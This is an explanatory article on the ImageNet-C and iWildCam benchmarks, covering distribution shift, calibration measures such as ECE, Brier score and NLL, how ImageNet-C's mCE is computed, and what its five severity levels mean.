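# ImageNet-C and iWildCam: testing classifiers and their uncertainty estimates under distribution shift

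## Distribution shift, confidence and the measures used to check it

ImageNet-C and iWildCam are public benchmarks for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Both test how a classifier behaves under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is later used on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which consists of ordinary photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar damage added by an algorithm. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapted iWildCam, which tests a species classifier on photos from wildlife cameras that were not used to train it.

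Researchers use both benchmarks to measure a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift and to check whether its uncertainty estimates are still reliable. Explaining the second check requires some terminology.

### From an image to a confidence

A neural network ends its calculation on an image with one score per class, a real number known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, class k receives

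$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a three-class model scores a photo 2 for deer, 1 for cattle and 0 for dog. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model predicts deer, and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its top prediction, is 0.665. The three probabilities would add up to one for any image, even a blank frame, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to believe that predictions made with 0.665 confidence are correct two times in three.

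Calibration is the property of coming out right that often. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. They compared a 5-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network of a 2016 design on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, and its average confidence ran well above its accuracy.

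### Kinds of shift

A source of labelled images can be modelled as a probability distribution p(x, y) over images x and labels y. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different distribution q(x, y). Some authors use "OOD" only for images whose true class is not one of the classes the model can predict. In ImageNet-C and iWildCam, the true class is always one the model can predict.

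*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) distinguishes two simple ways for q to differ from p. Under covariate shift, the images change in frequency or appearance but the right label for a given image stays the same, as when a school bus is photographed in fog, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). The paper's example of label shift is a chest X-ray classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. By January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

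Label shift can spoil calibration even when the images in each class look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds on a diagnosis scale with its odds in the population. If the true January rate is 5%, the population odds have risen from 1:999 to 1:19, a factor of about 53. An X-ray whose correct probability was 10% in August should now get about 85%, but the model still gives it 10%. Covariate shift leaves the correct probability for each image unchanged, but the model's estimate may be poor for kinds of image that were rare or absent in its training set.

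A change of domain often changes both how the images look and how common each label is. Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras, each with its own distribution over images and labels. They call the setting domain generalization when the training and test domains do not overlap, and subpopulation shift when the same domains appear in both but in different proportions. A new wildlife camera has its own lighting, angle, background, vegetation and mix of animals. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists iWildCam as both a geographic shift and a prevalence shift.

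### Why uncertainty gets tested under shift

A model can be well calibrated on held-out images from the same source as its training data and badly overconfident on images from elsewhere. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, divides every logit by a single number T, chosen to fit a held-out set of labelled images. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the scores, so the predicted label stays the same. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the training, held-out and test images all come from one distribution. Where accuracy drops on new data, the old T is likely to be wrong, and the procedure cannot detect this.

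Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, showed this first on handwritten digits. They trained networks on ordinary digits, then rotated the test digits or shifted them sideways by growing amounts. Accuracy fell for every method they tried. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the unaltered test digits, but under shift nearly every other method except leaving the network uncorrected had a better Brier score (defined below). They argue that testing uncertainty estimates matters most under shift, because the data a deployed model receives change with the time of day, the season and many other factors. They ask only that confidence fall along with accuracy, so that users can see how much worse the model has become and the system can decline to answer when its confidence is low.

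### Shifts made and shifts found

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness, and natural if the test images are unmodified. ImageNet-C's shifts are synthetic, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed, can apply the same change to any photo, can adjust its strength, and can keep the correct label from the clean original.

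iWildCam is natural, and the advantages run the other way. The differences between cameras are ones that ecologists really face, but they arrive mixed together and have no dial. When a classifier does badly at a new site, its score alone cannot separate the effect of the lighting from that of the species mix.

The choice of test can change how well a method appears to perform. *AugMix* trains a network on heavily altered copies of its images. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that such methods do well on corrupted images but poorly on WILDS, the collection of datasets that includes iWildCam. Roschewitz and colleagues criticize most studies of calibration under shift for relying on synthetic corruptions alone.

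### Expected calibration error

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so calibration only shows up in groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, usually 10 to 20 bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

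Here is an invented example with 100 images and two occupied bins. Sixty images have a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. Forty have a mean confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.5. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Now let the images change so that accuracy falls to 0.5 in the first bin and 0.3 in the second, while confidence stays put:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36.

Real gaps between confidence and accuracy can be wider. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) above 55% for uncorrected ImageNet models on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses sketches instead of photographs.

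ECE is easy to read, which probably explains its popularity, but it depends on the bins. If the forty less confident predictions in the first example were right 75% of the time, the model would be overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE would be 0.12. Merging the two bins would make mean confidence and accuracy both 0.78, so ECE would drop to zero for the same predictions. Finer bins don't solve the problem, because each holds fewer images and gives a noisier estimate. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) adds that networks are typically so confident that the top one or two bins contribute most of the total. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that measured ECE also shrinks as the number of test images grows, even for a model whose calibration is fixed. ECEs from small and large test sets are therefore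 not quite comparable.

The standard version of ECE also uses only the top probability. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of two models that both predict "no creature" with equal confidence, but one puts most of the remaining probability on "animal" and the other on "person". ECE treats the two outputs as the same, though perhaps a self-driving car should not. Because the formula takes absolute values, it also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

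The most serious fault of ECE is that it is not a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. ECE fails this standard because a useless forecast can get a perfect score. For example, a classifier could ignore the image and give each of 1,000 equally common classes a probability of 0.001. It would be right once in a thousand times, which matches its confidence, so its ECE would be zero. Ovadia and colleagues likewise note that predicting the class frequencies for every input is calibrated but uninformative.

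A check on accuracy would catch that model, but not every model like it. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that a modified model can reach an ECE of zero with its accuracy intact and still lose all the image-by-image uncertainty, for example by keeping every predicted label and setting every confidence to the model's overall accuracy. On finite samples, ECE can even rank the true probabilities below uninformative forecasts. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who always answers 0.5 has an expected ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while one who states the true probabilities has an ECE of at least 1/3.

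### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

Two older measures are strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, averaged over images:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the photo scored earlier does show a deer, it contributes 0.335² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.18. If it shows a dog, it contributes about 1.33. The score uses every class probability and needs no bins. In this form it runs from 0 to 2, but Ovadia and colleagues and Lane also divide by the number of classes, which on ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes the number a thousand times smaller. It is worth checking which convention a paper follows before comparing its figures with anyone else's.

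What the Brier score misses is the cause of a bad result. It combines calibration with the ability to tell classes apart, and *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) objects that a complex model can score well through high accuracy alone. A decomposition helps here:

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination measures how far the forecasts separate the classes. Uncertainty depends only on the class frequencies in the test data, and equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always predicts those frequencies. In the 1,000-class example, that score is 0.999 and the other two terms are zero. The uncertainty term is constant across ImageNet-C because the same photos are reused, but it can differ between two sets of wildlife cameras that record different animals. Part of a change in Brier score between those sets may therefore come from the class frequencies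 rather than the model.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, used the decomposition to re-examine a recalibration method that had looked excellent on a calibration measure alone. The method adjusts each class's probability separately, by binning, and does not rescale the results to add up to one. Averaged over seven networks on CIFAR-100, it cut miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 (per-class Brier units, times 100), but discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128, the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

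Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as cross-entropy or log loss, looks at the probability given to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

The deer photo contributes 0.41 if it shows a deer and 2.41 if it shows a dog. NLL has no upper limit. A probability of one in a million on the true class adds 13.8, and a probability of zero makes the whole score infinite. This is defensible because a good forecaster should not rule out something that then happens, but a few mislabelled test images can dominate the result. Like the Brier score, NLL mixes accuracy with calibration.

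NLL is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, which is one source of overconfidence. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL rose.

Because each measure misses something, it makes sense to report a calibration error alongside a proper score. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends deriving both from the same measure of distance. Roschewitz and colleagues report ECE with the Brier score.

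### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is a set of labels that a model outputs instead of a single label. It is meant to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of test cases whose prediction set contains the true label. Papers on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, use "coverage" for the fraction of inputs that get an answer. That fraction is better called the answered share, and it can be 90% even when most of the answers are wrong.

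## How ImageNet-C is made and scored

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50,000 photos that researchers keep out of training. To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote algorithms that imitate 15 kinds of image damage, each at five strengths. They applied all 75 combinations to each validation photo, which produced 3.75 million images with the same labels as the original photos.

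Their target was average-case performance. An adversarial test looks for the small change to an image that does a particular classifier the most harm. Corruption robustness, as they define it, is expected accuracy under damage chosen without regard to the classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\bigl[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\bigr]$$

Here f is the classifier, D is the distribution of clean labelled images, and C is a set of corruptions. ImageNet-C contains the same number of images for each corruption, such as frosted glass or motion blur, although ideally each would appear as often as it does in the world.

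### The corruption types

The last column below gives the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, averaged over the five severity levels. Scoring uses this error rate as the baseline.

| Group | Corruption type | What it imitates | AlexNet's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6% |
| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3% |
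| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Glass blur | A frosted window | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion blur | A fast-moving camera | 78.6% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5% |
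| Digital | Contrast | Lighting conditions | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8% |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Lossy file compression | 60.7% |

Each type of damage has its own settings, which range from negligible at the low levels to very heavy at the top. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage from image to image within a level, so the fog, for example, is different in every photo.

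The four groups are partly a matter of convenience. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks for grouping corruptions by the benchmark's own design rather than by how images form. Glass blur, for example, shuffles pixels at random, and Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that it behaved more like noise than like blur in their experiments.

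Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which adds a second corruption to every image. A photo with Gaussian noise also has faint compression artefacts, and a photo in the JPEG category is compressed twice. Researchers can instead apply the corruptions in memory, without saving the images, but Mintun and colleagues warn that this can change the results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. On their project page, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend using the saved files, which give everyone the same pixels.

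ImageNet-C is meant to measure how a classifier handles types of image corruption that were absent from its training data. Its creators therefore discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. For tuning a method, they supply one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. Some later papers count these four as part of the benchmark. *SwordBench* (2026), for instance, describes ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions.

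### Corruption error and mCE

Scoring starts from the top-1 error rate, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the error rate of classifier f on corruption type c at severity level s, the corruption error (CE) is

$$\text{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better.

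Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier's error rates on fog at levels 1 to 5 are 40%, 52%, 64%, 76% and 88%, and AlexNet's are 62%, 74%, 82%, 88% and 94%. The sums are 320 and 400, so the corruption error is 320/400, or 80%. The classifier gets 64% of the foggy images wrong, which is four-fifths as many as AlexNet gets wrong.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some types of corruption are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change of brightness does. They note that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would make each corruption error a plain average error rate. But the choice of baseline affects how much each type counts. Lowering a classifier's average error by one percentage point takes 1.8 points off its corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet did fairly well, but only 1.1 points off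 its corruption error for impulse noise.

An mCE is thus a percentage of AlexNet's errors, not of images. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network long used as a standard reference model, had an mCE of 76.7 in the 2019 paper. Multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives an average error of about 61%. Some papers report this average and others report the mCE, so it is easy to mistakenly compare numbers on different scales. An mCE can also exceed 100, and guessing at random would give about 129.

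### Relative mCE

A classifier can do better on damaged images simply because it is better at classifying images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\bigr)}$$

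The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the 15 types. In the fog example, if the clean error is 24% for the new classifier and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error is (320 − 120)/(400 − 220), or 111%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every level of fog, but it loses more accuracy because of the fog.

ResNet-50 followed this pattern in 2019. It cut the clean error from AlexNet's 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE from 100 to 76.7, but its relative mCE rose to 105.0. Gaussian noise raised AlexNet's error by 45 points, to 88.6%, and ResNet-50's by 47 points, to about 71%. ResNet-50 did even worse relative to AlexNet on JPEG compression, where its relative corruption error was 132. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE improved from AlexNet to ResNet mostly because accuracy improved in general, and that robustness itself had barely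 changed.

That was not true of every network tested. DenseNet-121's clean error of 25.6% was slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4) was lower and its relative mCE (92.8) was much lower. The larger ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

A poor classifier can get a good relative mCE because its error has little room to rise. Random guessing is equally bad on clean and damaged images, so its relative mCE is zero. The relative score is therefore useful only next to the clean error. Read this way, disagreements between the two scores can be informative. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that match images to text, using corruptions tailored to six fields of application. CLIP had the lowest mCE in all six, but SigLIP had the better relative score in medical diagnosis and manufacturing quality control.

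### What the score measures

The mCE summarises accuracy under publicly known corruptions that are meant to leave the label unchanged. Each image has only one type of corruption, apart from the JPEG compression used to save the files, so the set has no equivalent of a photo taken in fog by a moving camera at dusk.

The assumption about labels is weakest at level 5. *SwordBench* omits that level because the damage often hides the object. If none of the object is visible, a wrong answer is weak evidence against the classifier. Yet studies of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to incoming images, often use only level 5. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) does so and cites five earlier papers for the practice. Neither choice yields an mCE, which needs all five levels. Results from level 5 alone will also usually look much worse than results averaged over all five.

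A classifier's confidence does not affect its mCE. Two classifiers that predict the same label for every image get the same mCE, even if one is 99% sure of each answer and the other is 40% sure. Temperature scaling leaves the predicted labels alone, so it cannot change a model's mCE either. A low mCE is therefore no evidence that a model's confidence is trustworthy, and calibration on ImageNet-C has to be measured separately. Hendrycks and Dietterich explained why they left probabilities out of the scores for ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark that measures how stable predictions are under tiny changes. Models differ in calibration, and they thought this would make scores based on probabilities hard to compare.

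### Training images that resemble the test

Because the 15 corruption types are public and fixed, a method can do well on them without being more robust to corruption in general. The variety of types makes this somewhat harder. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised images before passing them to ResNet-50, its mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the denoiser also blurred fine detail in images that had no noise.

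Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, has been far more successful. On the Hendrycks and Dietterich leaderboard for ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet alone, AugMix lowers the mCE to 65.3, and combining AugMix with another method, DeepAugment, lowers it to 53.6. Researchers usually leave the exact test corruptions out of this training. Mintun and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because other alterations can look much like the test corruptions.

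The first experiments tested motion blur on small images. Several networks each trained with a single basic transformation, and none trained with blur. Shifts, shears and rotations clearly reduced the error on blurred images, while colour changes did not help. The training recipe overlaid altered copies of each image, and a photo overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

To measure resemblance, they used the internal features of a trained network. Let f(t) be the average change in these features when a transformation t alters an image. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is then

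$$d = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \bigr\rVert$$

where A is a large sample of alterations from the scheme and the expectation runs over random versions of the corruption. They chose the minimum over the average because a few similar examples go a long way. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained any. Across 512 augmentation schemes on the small-image version of the benchmark, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, though it was poor for brightness.

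They then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 candidate corruptions that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The figures below are plain average error rates.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over standard training, old and new set |
|---|---|---|---|
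| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 and 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 and 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 and 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 and 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C. On a new set of unfamiliar corruptions, Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. Greater difficulty alone does not explain these drops, because robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, and a small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% to 41.1%.

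So part of the progress was specific to the benchmark and part was real, and the proportions differ a lot between methods. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Mintun and colleagues point out that without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be barely better than standard training. They recommend treating corruption types like any other small dataset and holding some back for the final test. They think the four official validation types are too similar to the test types to serve this purpose.

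### Damage already in the training data

Training sets of billions of web images contain blur, noise and compression even when no one adds them deliberately through augmentation. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) argues that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on such data, and that high scores may reflect exposure to these corruptions more than an ability to generalise.

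The LAION-C paper argues that ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on large web datasets such as LAION, a public collection of web images. Searching LAION for the corruptions' names turns up pictures with very similar damage. Modern models' scores have levelled off at a high value on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad classes. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two image collections differ, is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, compared with about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, the paper's proposed replacement benchmark.

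LAION-C has six deliberately artificial distortions, also at five levels. One rebuilds the photo as a mosaic of other pictures, one redraws it in bent vertical lines, and one covers it with small stickers cut from other photos. The others are digital glitches, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Accuracy varies widely between models on this set. In the same 16-class task, a large model called EVA-G averages 67.5% and a ResNet-50 averages 19.9%.

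The comparison of difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues tuned the top level until either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, which partly guaranteed low scores. The search results and feature distances don't have this problem, and they are good evidence that the training data of web-trained models included ImageNet-C's kinds of corruption.

LAION-C gives some reason to doubt that exposure explains the high scores. Li and colleagues showed 19 people its distorted images, each for 2.5 seconds. The best participant averaged 55.2% and the group 47.0%, both below the best models, which had probably never seen such distortions. Li and colleagues accept that these models have become better at handling unexpected input. They also suspect that the models sometimes identify the object from bits of background, since at the highest level the stickers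 cover about 92% of the object.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six families of altered images, including ImageNet-C, and counted how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Ten times more training data was associated with a reduction of only 3.2 percentage points in this rate, averaged over the six families. The best model, DINOv2, was trained on a curated collection and narrowly beat SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data. Curated photos can also be blurred or compressed, so DINOv2 may still have seen such images in training, but the quantity of web data is clearly not the main factor in robustness.

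The dispute matters less than it might seem for someone choosing a classifier, because a model that learned to handle blur by training on it can still handle blur. However, its score is no longer evidence of how it would handle damage that nobody anticipated. The score still provides that evidence for models trained only on ImageNet.

### Current results

*DINOv3* (2025) reports some of the strongest ImageNet-C results. The researchers froze each large pretrained network and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using ordinary ImageNet photos. Lower scores are better, and the scale is almost certainly mCE. If so, AlexNet's error rates can also be used to calculate the score each model would have if image damage didn't reduce its accuracy, which is a useful lower reference point.

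| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Score if damage cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 14.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 | 15.6 |

DINOv3 is within five points of its reference value, while the 2019 ResNet-50 was 46 points above its own value of 30.9. The best large models can therefore gain little more on ImageNet-C except by becoming more accurate on clean photos. The benchmark still separates models that perform similarly on clean images. For example, PEcore and SigLIP 2 differ by 0.2 points in clean accuracy but by more than 7 points on ImageNet-C.

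Researchers still use ImageNet-C, increasingly alongside other test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a new training method, averages the mCE over 100-class versions of four sets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC (12 corruptions that account for the scene's three-dimensional layout) and a corrupted copy of a newer ImageNet test set. Small models still misclassify many corrupted images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers, slimmed down to run faster, on ImageNet-C-bar at level 5. Their accuracy was between 60% and 67% on brownish noise but below 20% on the inverse sparkles corruption.

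## What the five severity levels mean

A severity level in ImageNet-C is a position in a list of five settings. The benchmark's code has a separate function for each corruption type, and each function contains its own list. For Gaussian noise, the settings are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. Level 3 selects the third, so the function adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 to a photo whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022), which reuses this code, also defines a level as a choice of one or more parameter values.

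Hendrycks and Dietterich say they wanted several levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, but they give no rule for choosing the settings. The values follow no obvious rule either. Brightness goes up in equal steps, while the contrast setting falls by a quarter between levels 1 and 2 and by half between levels 4 and 5. They may well have picked the values by eye.

### The settings

The table gives one setting for each of four corruption types in ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, a companion benchmark of photos 32 pixels wide. The numbers come from YAMLE, a machine-learning library that includes an adapted copy of the original code. Its list of changes includes image sizes, the removal of an adversarial attack and a new way of drawing motion blur, but not the corruption strengths.

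| Corruption type and setting | Benchmark | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| JPEG compression: quality | ImageNet-C | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG compression: quality | CIFAR-10-C | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
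| Contrast: share kept | ImageNet-C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Contrast: share kept | CIFAR-10-C | 75% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| Elastic transformation: largest shift, as a share of image width | ImageNet-C | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Elastic transformation: largest shift, as a share of image width | CIFAR-10-C | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 3% |

A lower JPEG quality means heavier compression. The contrast setting is the share of each pixel's difference from the photo's average colour that remains.

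Many corruption types have more than one setting, and a higher level does not always change all of them. Fog has a thickness and a roughness, and levels 3 and 4 differ only in roughness. Two of the four extra validation types switch to a different effect partway up the scale. Saturation reduces the colour in a photo at levels 1 and 2 and exaggerates it from level 3 upwards. Spatter is water at levels 1 to 3 and mud at levels 4 and 5, so a classifier that does well at level 3 and fails at level 4 may just be better with water than with mud.

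### The same level on smaller images

Level 3 corrupts images by different amounts in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, at 0.10, falls between ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2. For the contrast corruption, level 3 in CIFAR-10-C equals level 1 in ImageNet-C. The JPEG compression settings don't overlap, because the lowest quality in CIFAR-10-C (40) is higher than the highest in ImageNet-C (25). A third set of values, for images 64 pixels wide, lies in between for noise and JPEG compression but matches ImageNet-C for contrast.

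The milder values are presumably deliberate, because noise that leaves a large photo readable could make a 32-pixel one unreadable. This makes it hard to say which benchmark is harsher for a classifier at a given level, and the same level number does not imply equal difficulty. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, tests at level 5 on both benchmarks and describes the two set-ups as consistent, although the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise is 0.10 on the benchmark with 32-pixel photos and 0.38 on the other.

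The files do not record corruption strength. In each CIFAR-10-C file, the first 10,000 images are level 1 and the last 10,000 are level 5 (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*).

### Measuring the damage

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, measures how each severity level changes a photo. The researchers applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types and the four validation types to 5,000 photos from COCO, a dataset used to test object detectors. They compared each damaged photo with its clean original and averaged the results.

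One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the size of the change at each pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared difference between the damaged and clean pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means less damage. At 20 dB, the typical pixel error is a tenth of the full range from black to white, and each further drop of 10 dB multiplies the squared error by ten.

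A second measure, LPIPS, runs both photos through a trained neural network and compares the resulting features. LPIPS is zero for identical photos and rises as they look less alike.

| Corruption type | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| JPEG compression | PSNR (dB) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 25.5 | 24.4 |
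| Brightness | PSNR (dB) | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Elastic transformation | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Gaussian noise | LPIPS | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| JPEG compression | LPIPS | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Elastic transformation | LPIPS | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

From level 1 to level 5, the squared error grows about fifteen-fold for Gaussian noise and about 2.4-fold for JPEG compression. Level 5 JPEG compression changes a photo less than level 1 Gaussian noise when measured by PSNR, and about as much as level 2 noise when measured by LPIPS. By both measures, level 5 is milder for JPEG compression than for Gaussian noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls levels 1, 3 and 5 mild, moderate and severe for every corruption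 type, but these figures do not support using the same labels across types.

The steps between levels are also uneven within a single corruption type. Fog barely changes between levels 3 and 4, as its settings suggest. Glass blur scores slightly better at level 2 than at level 1 (23.7 against 23.5 dB), probably because it shuffles the pixels twice at level 1 but only once, over a longer distance, at level 2. On LPIPS, though, glass blur gets steadily worse as the level rises.

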